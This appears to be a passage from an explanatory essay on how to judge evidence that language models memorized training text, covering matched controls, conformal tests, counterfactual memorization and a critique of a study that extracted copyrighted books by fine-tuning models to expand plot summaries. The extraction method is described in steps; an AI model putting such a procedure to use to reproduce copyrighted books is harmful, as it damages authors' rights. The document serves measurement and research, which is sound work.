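When a language model outputs a passage from its training data, the strength of the evidence for memorization depends on how likely the model would have been to produce the passage without having seen it. A model can produce a passage it has never seen if the passage is predictable enough. For example, any competent model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", so this output doesn't show that the model memorized a particular page of numbers.

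### The fifty-token convention

Researchers have mostly assumed that a match of about 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words, is too long to be a coincidence. This rule of thumb grew out of work by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and others from 2021 onwards. Cooper and colleagues recount that Carlini's team, whose 2021 paper was the first to extract training text from a large language model, immediately ran into false positives. The model gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to repetitions of "I love you", neither of which showed memorization. The team therefore kept only text that was unexpectedly likely compared with a baseline from either a smaller language model or an ordinary file-compression program.

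Later studies also preferred passages that are hard to predict, and prompts that are short or look random. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give these habits a partial justification. If a tester tries a set of prompts *P*, and *U* is the set of outputs that could plausibly follow them, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} \lesssim \frac{|P|}{|U|}$$

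where the vertical bars mean "the number of items in". The reasoning is like that of a lottery. Suppose a model never trained on a passage, and a million continuations of the prompt are equally likely to be the one the author wrote. The model's top continuation then has a one in a million chance of being the right one. A tester who tries 100 prompts gets 100 such chances, so the probability of a false match is at most one in 10,000.

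This is why a longer match is stronger evidence of memorization. If there are only two plausible choices at every token, there are 1,024 possible passages of 10 tokens and about 10¹⁵ of 50 tokens. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is nearly 1 for 10 tokens, which makes it useless, and about one in a trillion for 50 tokens.

The bound relies on the simplifying assumption that all plausible outputs are about equally likely beforehand, which isn't true of real prose. If a passage is so conventional that each token has a 90% chance of being the model's top choice, a model that never saw it has about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right, even if many other continuations are possible. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the sets of plausible outputs and prompts are hard to measure, but they argue that the outputs so outnumber the prompts that the false-positive rate is effectively zero. That is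 probably right for a paragraph of a news story, which could have continued in countless ways. It is much less safe for a software licence or a legal formula, and a tester can't use the bound to determine which kind of text they have.

### Measuring the false-positive rate

Cooper and colleagues replace the assumption with a measurement. They use a conformal test, a standard statistical method that compares one score with a ranking of others. It has four steps:

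1. Fix everything in advance: the model, the prompts, the decoding rule, the way of scoring a text, and the target false-positive rate *α*. The score measures how easily the model produces the text, for example the generation probability of its ending after its opening.
2. Choose *N* controls, which are texts from outside the training data that otherwise match the candidate (the text under suspicion).
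3. Score the candidate and the controls in exactly the same way.
4. Compute the candidate's p-value, and claim memorization only if it is no greater than *α*.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N + 1}$$

With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, a candidate passes if four controls score at least as high as it does, because *p* is then 5/5,001, or 0.09998%. If five do, *p* is 6/5,001, about 0.12%, and the candidate fails. A candidate therefore has to score higher than the fifth-highest control, and a tie fails. The numerator counts the candidate itself as well as those controls, so *p* can never fall below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, however high the candidate scores. For the same reason, reaching 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

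The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the candidate was not in the training data, and the tester chose the controls by the same rule as the candidate, then the candidate's score is one more draw from the same pool. It is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 in 5,001 chance of landing in the top five. This reasoning does not require the scores to follow a bell curve, unlike the textbook glass analysis that Lund and Iyer criticized.

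The test needs controls that match the candidate in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score. Neither the controls nor near-copies of them can be in the training data. A control that was in the training data tends to score high, which raises the cutoff and makes the test too conservative. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate would have been without training on it, the cutoff is too low and the true false-positive rate is higher than the stated one.

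The second failure is more dangerous and hard to rule out. Testers usually choose control texts written after the model's training data ends. Zhang and colleagues object that such texts mention newer events and may differ in subject and style, so an older text could score higher even if the model had never seen it. Cooper and colleagues accept that researchers can't guarantee a close match, and ask them to report how they chose and checked their controls, which makes the problem visible but doesn't remove it.

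The guarantee is also an average over the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and the fifth-highest score as the cutoff, the true false-positive rate is above the nominal 0.1% for 44% of possible sets, but at most 0.18% for 95% of all possible sets. The guarantee also covers only one candidate text at a time. Someone who screens 5,000 texts that were never in the training data should expect about five false claims. Keeping the chance of any false claim to 0.1% across all 5,000 would require about five million controls under the usual correction for multiple tests.

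If a candidate falls below the cutoff, the test doesn't show whether the model memorized it, because the weights may encode it in a form that this prompt or decoding rule doesn't bring out. In their Wikipedia experiment, Cooper and colleagues used 50-token endings and set the cutoff so that about 99.9% of other texts would fall below it. More than 97% of training passages fell below it too. Falling below the cutoff therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, which is close enough to 1 for a tester to ignore.

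### What a match of ten or fifty tokens is worth

In that experiment, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the 10-token endings of 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the 5,000 controls, which came from entries dated 2024. The control rate is the false-positive floor, and it is 24% of the training rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction is therefore no more than the model achieves on text it never saw, though we can't tell from these rates which reproduced passages make up that quarter. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the controls, with the control rate coming from the one contaminated control.

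Cooper and colleagues don't turn these rates into likelihood ratios, but the arithmetic is short. For a 10-token match, 7.54 divided by 1.84 gives a ratio of about 4.1 in favour of membership. By Bayes' rule, even prior odds become a probability of about 80% that the passage was in the training data. Prior odds of one to 100 become only about 4%, which is why most matches are false alarms when training text is rare. The same calculation works for other lengths they tried:

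| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | Other passages reproduced | Likelihood ratio | Probability of membership, from even odds | From odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 1.1 | 53% | 1% |
| 3 tokens | about 32% | about 22% | 1.5 | 59% | 1% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 | 80% | 4% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | under 0.06% | 12 or more | 92% or more | 11% or more |

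The last row needs explanation. A thorough check found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls, and the model reproduced none of the remaining 4,988 at 50 tokens. But at 95% confidence, no matches in 4,988 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.06%, which would give a ratio of only about 12. Lund and Iyer found the same difficulty with a fingerprint score higher than any on record. The real ratio for 50 tokens may well be in the thousands or millions, but the experiment is too small to show it, so that claim relies on the argument about how many ways a passage could have gone.

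These ratios are averages over Wikipedia passages, but reproducing ten tokens of an unusual sentence is better evidence of memorization than reproducing ten tokens of "is an unincorporated community in". The figure of 4.1 may also be too high. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict simply because they cover newer events, the 1.84% understates how often a model would have guessed the older passages without training on them.

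*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. Its headline measure counts every matching run of five or more words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) calls this procedure invalid because five words is far below the usual standard and the study has no negative controls to show how many matches are false positives. Cooper separately suspects that the prompts gave away some of the text. Plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had been asking Cooper about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* because they wanted to cite it as evidence.

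Five words are about seven tokens. OLMo 2's rate of reproducing unseen Wikipedia text fell from about 22% at three tokens to under 2% at ten, so a count of seven-token matches could easily include many accidental ones. But the Wikipedia test used a different procedure, so its figures don't show how many of the book matches are accidental. Finding out would require running the book procedure on books published after the model was trained. The model may still have memorized the books, but the count isn't good evidence of how much of them it memorized.

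### The calibrated memorization rate

To estimate how much of a collection a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues subtract the false positives. For a cutoff *τ*, they define the calibrated memorization rate as

$$M(\tau) = G(\tau) - \text{FPR}(\tau)$$

where *G* is the share of training passages that score above the cutoff and FPR is the share of matched non-training passages that do. A drug trial uses the same logic when it subtracts the recovery rate in the placebo group. For the 10-token greedy test, the result is 7.54 − 1.84 = 5.7%. If the controls match well, this is a minimum, since some memorized passages will score below the cutoff.

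Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no for each passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore also computed the exact probability of each ending under top-k sampling with *k* = 40, which let them choose the cutoff. To keep false positives to about 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95, because many unseen endings of that length are easy to guess. A 50-token ending needed only about nine in a million, because hardly any unseen ending got even that far. (Whether a text that improbable matters in practice is another question, which arises most sharply for whole books.)

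At these cutoffs, the calibrated memorization rate was 1.06% for 10 tokens and 2.64% for 50, even though the raw count of reproduced passages was ten times as high at 10 tokens as at 50. A study that reports only raw matches can therefore appear to find more memorization by using shorter passages, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

At the strictest settings, a few contaminated controls can greatly change the result. At the lowest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls allow, the cutoff is the single highest control score. With the 12 contaminated passages included, the calibrated rate for 50 tokens was 0.44%. It rose to 3.06% after the researchers removed them, so the contamination had hidden most of the memorization that the test could detect.

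Subtracting the controls also helps when comparing models. Larger models are better at predicting all text, so they could reproduce more training passages without having memorized more. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, using plain sampling and the cleaned controls. With false positives held to about 1%, the calibrated rates were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%, so the larger models had memorized more. With false positives held to 0.1%, the two largest models both had rates of about 3.7%.

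### When the text was not in the training data

Even a long exact match can mislead, because models sometimes complete texts that their developers had removed from the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by training models twice.

The researchers first trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted the model with 25 of them and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 sequences this way. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of the completed sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch on the rest and repeated the prompts. The new models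 still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

The sequences were on the list because a nearly identical model had already completed them, so the list was full of text that is widely copied or easy to predict. Ordinary unseen text is completed far less often, as the Wikipedia controls show, so the 40% should not be read as a false-positive rate.

The 40% also depends on what counts as deleting a text. Liu and colleagues took a few randomly chosen sequences that the new model could still complete, searched the original training data for similar text, and found near-copies of every one. When they instead deleted any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, the share that the new model could complete fell to about 1%. Those remaining sequences were mostly patterns that a model can work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. They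 report no case of a model creatively reinventing a passage.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model with 1,000 memorized sequences. Many of the texts the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. People copy this sort of text with small changes, so deleting the exact version may leave these variants behind.

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies count as members of the training set. On their definition, a model that completes a famous quotation after one exact version was removed from its training data has memorized the quotation from the remaining versions, so the case isn't a counterexample to using extraction as evidence of memorization. They add that Liu and colleagues didn't remove near-copies from the texts they treated as absent from training. This answers the 40% figure well. It answers the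 1% figure less well, since the five-token filter must have removed many near-copies, but the remaining completions in that case are predictable patterns, which matched controls would reveal.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a New York Times article, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case. They then briefly trained existing models on the damaged copies alone. Even a model with half a billion weights could complete one of the originals word for word after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. Those copies all differed from the original by more than a few tokens, so under a strict definition the text would count as absent from the training data, even though the model plainly learned it from them.

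Nobody in this dispute has produced an example of a model completing a long, unpredictable passage by luck, so a match of that kind remains good evidence that the wording was in the model's training data. It is weaker evidence of where the developer got the wording. A newspaper would need more than the match to prove that the developer copied its website rather than some of the many pages that quote it.

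### Training the model again without the text

Matched controls hold the model fixed and vary the text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a skeptic wants to hold the text fixed and see how predictable it is to models trained without it. In their example, a quirk of training leads half of all models trained without a text to assign it high probability, while none assign high probability to any of the controls. The estimated false-positive rate from the controls would then be zero, though the true rate for that text is 50%. Such a quirk is hard to imagine for 50 tokens of unusual prose, but the controls alone can't rule it out.

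Counterfactual memorization is the direct answer. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (the lead author is a different Zhang), define it for a document *x* as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid \text{trained without } x]$$

The 𝔼 is an average over many models, each trained on a random part of the data, and accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. To avoid training new models for every document, the researchers trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. For any one document, about 100 models were trained on it and about 300 were not.

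A report about job discrimination written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models trained without it. A news story about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Notices about new stock options, which differed in little more than the company and the figures, scored about 0.04. Leaving one of these notices out of the training data hardly changes how well a model predicts it, because the model learns the wording from the others.

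This score measures the right thing for a private letter that exists in one copy, but it can be badly misleading for a famous text. If a thousand websites quote the opening of a novel, deleting one of them from the training data changes almost nothing, so the score will be close to zero even though the model's weights encode the passage. A researcher would have to delete every copy and near-copy, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues show how difficult that is.

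Researchers rarely use this measure, mainly because it requires so much training. The 400 models had about 112 million weights each, and OLMo 2 32B is nearly 300 times as large. The method of training on random quarters of the data also requires hundreds of models. Checking a few chosen passages in an existing model usually requires a new training run for each passage. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) needed 50 extra runs for 50 short passages, with models of only 124 million weights. For a commercial model, an outsider usually knows neither the full training data nor the exact procedure, and even the developer would have to repeat the whole training.

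Tiwari and colleagues offer a test that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. It compares how likely a passage's ending is after its own opening with how likely that ending is, on average, after openings drawn at random from the training data. If the ending is likely after almost any opening, they attribute it to common wording. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorized did not count as memorized under this test. Across 50 passages, its scores correlated fairly well with counterfactual memorization (0.71), but the endings were names such as "United States of America", so this is weak evidence about whole paragraphs.

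The 55% to 90% range seems inconsistent with the Wikipedia experiment, where almost no unseen text of 50 tokens passed. One likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. A licence notice that appears throughout the training data may be probable after many openings because the weights encode it word for word. Tiwari and colleagues would class the notice as common text, but comparing it with matched notices the model had never seen could still show that the model memorized it.

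## Can the prompt supply the text that the model seems to remember?

If someone tells a chatbot "Repeat after me" and adds a paragraph, it will usually output the paragraph. This doesn't show that its weights encode the paragraph, because the model can copy it from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues ran this experiment on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an instruction-following model, with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model reproduced both kinds at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a successful repetition is no evidence of memorization. A tester who tried only the training passages might have mistaken the copying for memorization.

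Carlini's team noticed this problem in 2021. They found no simple change to their definition of extraction that would exclude such prompts, so they banned them. The conformal test works without a ban because copying raises the controls' scores as much as the candidate's, so no score passes the cutoff. This helps because many prompts supply the text less obviously, and a tester can't list them all in advance.

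### Short prompts found by search

In 2024, Schwarzschild and others proposed a test that treats memorization as compression. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, a computer searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and the test is positive if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. The idea is that a shorter prompt can't contain the whole sentence, so the rest must come from the weights. One sentence that tested positive was the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

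Cooper and colleagues got the same result for Gretzky's line with Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta. They then succeeded with a sentence of similar length that the model can't have memorized, because the basketball player Jalen Brunson said it during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended.

Getting a sentence from a shorter prompt proves little, because the prompt itself could carry enough information to specify the sentence. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen prompt token can carry up to about 15 bits. If the model gives each correct next token in an ordinary sentence a probability of about one in 16, each token takes about 4 bits to specify, and a 12-token sentence takes about 48. Four prompt tokens could in principle carry that much. No real search comes close to that limit, but the test only requires a prompt of fewer than 12 tokens.

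Cooper and colleagues don't conclude that Llama 2 never memorized Gretzky's constantly quoted line. Their example shows that the test can give a false positive, but not how often. To find that out, someone would have to run the test on many sentences of both kinds.

The search works because it uses the target sentence to choose the prompt. The original text can also influence the prompt less obviously, whenever testers write prompts with that text in front of them.

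### Turning plot summaries back into novels

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from plot summaries alone. (This is a different Liu from the one whose team deleted sequences from training data.) The paper first appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised.

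They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. Each summary was about half as long as its excerpt, named the characters and kept the original order of the sentences. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on new examples) to turn summaries back into excerpts. Finally, they gave the fine-tuned models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning.

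The within-author experiments used 30 test books by 15 authors, and the fine-tuning examples for each came from other books by its author. In the cross-author experiments, the examples came only from Haruki Murakami's work, and the 51 test books were by 32 other writers.

The headline percentages come from a measure called book memorization coverage. For each book and model, the researchers calculated it in four steps:

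1. Give the model the summary of each excerpt and sample 100 completions at temperature 1.
2. Compare every completion with the whole book, ignoring punctuation, and mark each run of five or more consecutive words in the book that the completion matches.
3. Unmark any run of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and discard what remains of a match if it is shorter than five words.
4. Pool the marks from all the completions for all the excerpts, and divide the number of marked words by the number of words in the book.

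A test book has about 300 excerpts on average, so each score pools about 30,000 completions. A five-word phrase that turns up in one completion in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which is enough to count. A completion can also match any part of the book, not just the excerpt its prompt described.

As a result, similar scores can rest on very different evidence. These are some of the results for GPT-4o in the cross-author experiments:

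| Book | Coverage before fine-tuning | Coverage after | Longest run in one completion | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
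| *Portnoy's Complaint* | 4.0% | 20.1% | 20 words | 0 |

The fine-tuned model covered about half of each of two books, *Between the World and Me* by Ta-Nehisi Coates and *The Client* by John Grisham. It reproduced 354 consecutive words from Coates's book, but never more than 20 in a row from Grisham's.

### Objections to the coverage measure

In the September 2026 critique of the study, Cooper objected to the five-word minimum and argued that combining weak matches doesn't make them strong evidence unless someone has measured how many would occur by chance. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, Cooper found coverage between 20% and 51% even though no completion had reproduced more than 20 consecutive words from its own excerpt.

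The summaries may also supply some of the matching words. The summary of the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* mentions a man who "claims to be training a mouse circus", and the novel says "he was training a mouse circus". A model that writes the novel's six words could easily have built them from the summary. Step 3 doesn't catch this, because the summary and the match share only four words in a row. (It does catch "old man with a big mustache", which is in both.)

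On average, a summary contained 57% of the names in its excerpt and 20% of the other substantial words. Cooper found that the released code for GPT-4o also included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order and omit no detail. A match that contains an unusual name may look like memorization even though the prompt supplied the name.

Given the same summaries before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered only 7.36% of the average book, which suggests that the summaries alone don't explain the fine-tuned model's matches. But in Liu and colleagues' examples, the original model wrote ornate paraphrases full of invented detail. Cooper suggests that fine-tuning on real novels might make a model better at turning a summary into the kind of sentence a novelist would write. If so, the fine-tuned model would match more of the book by chance, and the original model's score would be too low a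 baseline.

Cooper's main complaint is that the study has no control on newly published books. The researchers did run a different control, in which they fine-tuned the models on 5,736 computer-generated stories instead of real novels and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described the result as near-zero extraction, but by their own measure the outputs covered 19.4% of the book for GPT-4o, 28.2% for Gemini and 20.3% for DeepSeek. Cooper points out that a score of 19.4% can't count as near zero in a control and also as evidence that a model has memorized a fifth of a book. In the main experiment, GPT-4o's score for Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint* was almost the same.

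### The case for memorization

Some of the matches are too long to be accidents. Given a summary of about 140 words, DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay on self-respect, including remarks about Waterloo, Napoleon and cricket that weren't in the summary. Cooper accepts that a model could not reproduce even 200 consecutive words from a summary alone. Before fine-tuning, the longest passage GPT-4o reproduced from any of the 81 books was 26 words.

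The long runs can't have come from the fine-tuning data either. A model fine-tuned only on Murakami reproduced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, which wasn't in that data. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random pairs of fine-tuning author and test author, and coverage differed from the Murakami results by only about 3% on average. They also report that fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. These results rule out that the model had merely learned the test author's style, but the summaries could still have leaked text, because every test prompt described the passage under test.

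The synthetic stories are a more useful control for long runs. On *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o's longest run was 18 words after fine-tuning on the synthetic stories and 425 after fine-tuning on Murakami. The other two models still produced runs of up to 64 words (Gemini) and 90 words (DeepSeek) after fine-tuning on the synthetic stories. So fine-tuning on real prose brings out much more of the book, but synthetic stories don't remove all signs of memorization.

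The best evidence against leakage from the prompt comes from completions that reproduced parts of the book the prompt hadn't summarized. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the distinct runs longer than 20 words matched an excerpt whose summary wasn't in the prompt, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. Given a summary of a debate about dignity in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, DeepSeek began with a loose version of the debate, then reproduced about 150 words of a passage on great butlers from eight excerpts later. The summary named the theme and some characters, but couldn't have supplied those sentences.

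The researchers present this as evidence that the weights link passages by meaning. It also suggests that they could limit leakage, using the outputs they already have, by calculating coverage only from matches where the prompt described a different part of the book. Names and recurring phrases would still leak, but much less of the passage itself would.

Coverage was also higher for more popular books. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of reader ratings on Goodreads was 0.70. This is consistent with memorization, since popular books have more copies and quotations online. But popular novels may also use more predictable prose.

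The three models' scores were also closely correlated (0.90 or higher), and the models tended to reproduce the same words. Shared training data would explain this, but so would common phrases and identical summaries, which would produce accidental matches in the same places. The agreement is much more persuasive for long runs of words than for five-word ones.

### What the revised paper adds

Liu and colleagues don't cite Cooper's critique in the latest version of their paper, but they answer part of it by adding two controls for chance matches. Both controls use the 30 books from the within-author experiments. In the first, they paired each book with three random unrelated books. On average, five-word runs from an unrelated book covered 0.90% of the book it was paired with. In the second, they replaced the unrelated book's text with completions that the fine-tuned models had written from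 that book's summaries, and coverage rose to 11.10%.

Pooling probably explains the rise from 0.90% to 11.10%. There was nothing to memorize in either comparison, but the second used 100 completions for every excerpt instead of a single book. Accidental matches therefore account for about 11 percentage points, compared with average scores of 35.24% in the within-author experiments and 48.54% in the cross-author ones. The cross-author comparison is rougher because those books differ from the 30 used as controls. Coincidence alone can't explain the averages, though it could explain about half of GPT-4o's 20.1% for *Portnoy's Complaint*.

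The control also supports Cooper's suspicion about fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered about 7% of these 30 books when given the right summaries, whereas the three fine-tuned models covered 11% when given summaries of the wrong books. Fine-tuning on novels evidently makes accidental matches more common, so the paper's before-and-after comparisons of coverage exaggerate how much memorized text fine-tuning brought out.

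But this control can't detect leakage, because its prompts described other books. Nobody yet knows how much of the remaining 24 points in the within-author experiments, or 37 in the cross-author ones, is memorization and how much comes from the summaries.

The revised paper examines whether more informative summaries produced longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the researchers compared four measures of overlap between summary and excerpt with the longest match for that excerpt. No correlation exceeded 0.09 in either direction. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't account for the long runs, but weak evidence about the short ones. Because the analysis uses only the longest match for each excerpt, an excerpt could gain dozens of five-word matches from its summary without changing the result. A few runs of hundreds of words can also obscure small differences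 among the other longest matches.

The breakdown by length matters most for interpreting the headline percentages. In the cross-author experiments, 76.6% of the covered words are in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% are in runs of 50 or more. At those proportions, a book with the average coverage of 48.54% would have about 37% of its words in runs of fewer than ten words and less than 3% in runs of at least 50. In *Coraline*, however, runs of 50 or more words cover 68.9% of the book.

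### Which claims survive?

None of Cooper's objections refutes the claim that these models memorized long passages from many copyrighted books, or the claim that fine-tuning them on one author's work can make them produce passages by another. Neither claim depends on the coverage measure, because individual completions contain runs of hundreds of words from the books.

The long runs alone show that most of *Coraline* is memorized, but there is no comparable evidence that GPT-4o memorized 47% of *The Client*. It may have memorized some of the book, but short matches pooled over tens of thousands of completions can't show how much.

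Even for *Coraline*, the matching pieces come from many completions, with invented text between them, so the percentage doesn't mean that the model output most of the book as a readable copy. Someone would need the original book to write the summaries, pick out the matching pieces and put them in order. That doesn't weaken the evidence of memorization, but it matters for the paper's suggestion that such outputs could replace the book in the market.

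The researchers also argue that at least some of the models probably trained on complete pirated books. They searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest runs from each book and, on average, found no exact copy of 61% of them. The share with no match fell to 26% when they ignored capitals and punctuation. Of the 81 test books, 80 are in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books.

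This is some evidence about the source, but it is weaker than the evidence the long runs provide about memorization. The paper counted one of its examples, a passage from Veronica Roth's *Divergent*, as missing even though a website in one of the collections contains it. Stray formatting and other details had interrupted the text. The researchers also don't know exactly what web text the three companies used.

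The best way to settle the percentages would be to run the control that Cooper asked for, repeating the whole procedure, from the summaries to the pooling, on books published after the models were trained. The new books should resemble the old ones, as in the Wikipedia controls, and the researchers should check that no earlier drafts or extracts were online. Only the difference between the two sets of scores would then count as memorization.

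Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs for all 81 books cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. At that rate, outputs for 20 new novels would cost less than $3,000, provided that OpenAI still allows the same fine-tuning. Most of the 47% for *The Client* would probably be memorization if comparable new thrillers scored 15%, but almost none of it would be if they scored 45%.

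## Does a model contain a text that it would almost never produce?

Someone who can download a model's weights can calculate the probability that it will generate a given passage without waiting for the passage to appear in its outputs. They run the model once on the prompt followed by the passage, which gives the probability of each token in the passage, given the text before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the true text supplies the context at each step, even where the model would have chosen a different token.

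This method can measure probabilities far too small to show up in any sample. If a passage has probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance of missing it every time. When *p* is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* tries. For a passage of 50 tokens:

| Generation probability | Typical probability per token | Tries for a 95% chance | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
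|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.87 | about 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.81 | about 100,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.48 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | about a million years |
| 10⁻²¹ | 0.38 | 3 × 10²¹ | nearly 7 times the age of the universe |

With plain sampling, every text has some probability of appearing, including novels that nobody has written yet. Cooper and colleagues argue that a book's probability should therefore be compared with the probability the model gives to similar text it was not trained on. They are responding to some people's claim that a model reproducing a book is like a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type Shakespeare by chance.

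### Four books and their successors

To make that comparison for whole books, they took four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data and paired each with one the same author published after the training cutoff. They slid a window along each book, using 50 tokens as the prompt and scoring the next 50 under top-k sampling with *k* = 40. The windows overlapped heavily, so each character fell inside many scored passages.

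The highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten, became the threshold for the earlier one. Coverage is the share of the earlier book's characters that lie in at least one passage scoring above the threshold. (This coverage has nothing to do with the five-word measure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.)

| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with the threshold 100,000 times higher |
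|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none | effectively none |

The evidence that a model memorized passages with probabilities as low as 10⁻²¹ comes from comparing two books. Once the researchers had removed quotations from *The Secret of Secrets*, none of its passages scored above that level, whereas passages covering two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did. A passage at 10⁻²¹ doesn't look memorized by itself, because the model gives its tokens a typical probability of 0.38 each, which is good prediction but not unusual.

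*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in the training data too, but only one of its passages beat the threshold.

### How good is the threshold?

Unlike the conformal test for Wikipedia passages, this test has no guaranteed false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, and even separate passages from the same chapter share characters and subject matter, so a book provides far fewer independent controls than it has windows. Cooper and colleagues describe the threshold as a measured maximum.

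A rough calculation suggests that luck isn't the main worry. Suppose both books in a pair contain 4,000 separate passages, the model has memorized neither book, and the passages are equally predictable. On average, one passage in the older book would then score higher than the best passage in the newer one. The result for *Killer Instinct* was close to this, but the results for the other three were very different.

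A systematic difference between the books is harder to dismiss. Reviews and synopses of *The Da Vinci Code* are all over the web, so a model could predict its names and plot more easily without having memorized its prose. Small advantages also compound. If each token is 26% more probable, a 50-token passage is about 100,000 times more probable. The last column of the table allows for an advantage of that size, and most of the coverage remains.

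A different control book might have set a much higher threshold. Lemley and Cooper report that, across their work on matched books, passages from outside the training data have had probabilities as high as 10⁻¹⁶. At that threshold, *The Da Vinci Code* would still have 55.6% coverage. The published figures don't show what coverage the other two books would have, because their raised thresholds are only 10⁻²² and 10⁻¹⁹.

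The maximum also varies widely between models. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold from *The Message* was 10⁻³⁶ instead of 10⁻²⁴. It would be more convincing to use several control books for each title and report the range of results, much as Lund and Iyer wanted forensic experts to report a range of likelihood ratios.

Quotations in control books cause a different problem. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the training data, and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. One famous line left in a control book could push the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorization in the book paired with it. The researchers therefore used the AI model Claude to search the web for earlier sources of the highest-scoring control passages, and had a person check each passage before removing it.

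They removed nothing from the books in the training data. That makes sense for measuring how much of a book's text the weights encode, but it means that quotations and standard notices count towards coverage. Lemley and Cooper observe that models often memorize a book's copyright notice even when they memorize nothing else in it. The percentages may therefore slightly overstate how much of each author's own writing the model memorized.

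Overall, there is good evidence that Llama 3.1 70B memorized large parts of three of these books, but not enough to support the decimal places in the table. The evidence is weak for books in general, because pairing requires an author who published a new book after the model's training data ended, and three of the four authors are very famous.

### From memorized to extractable

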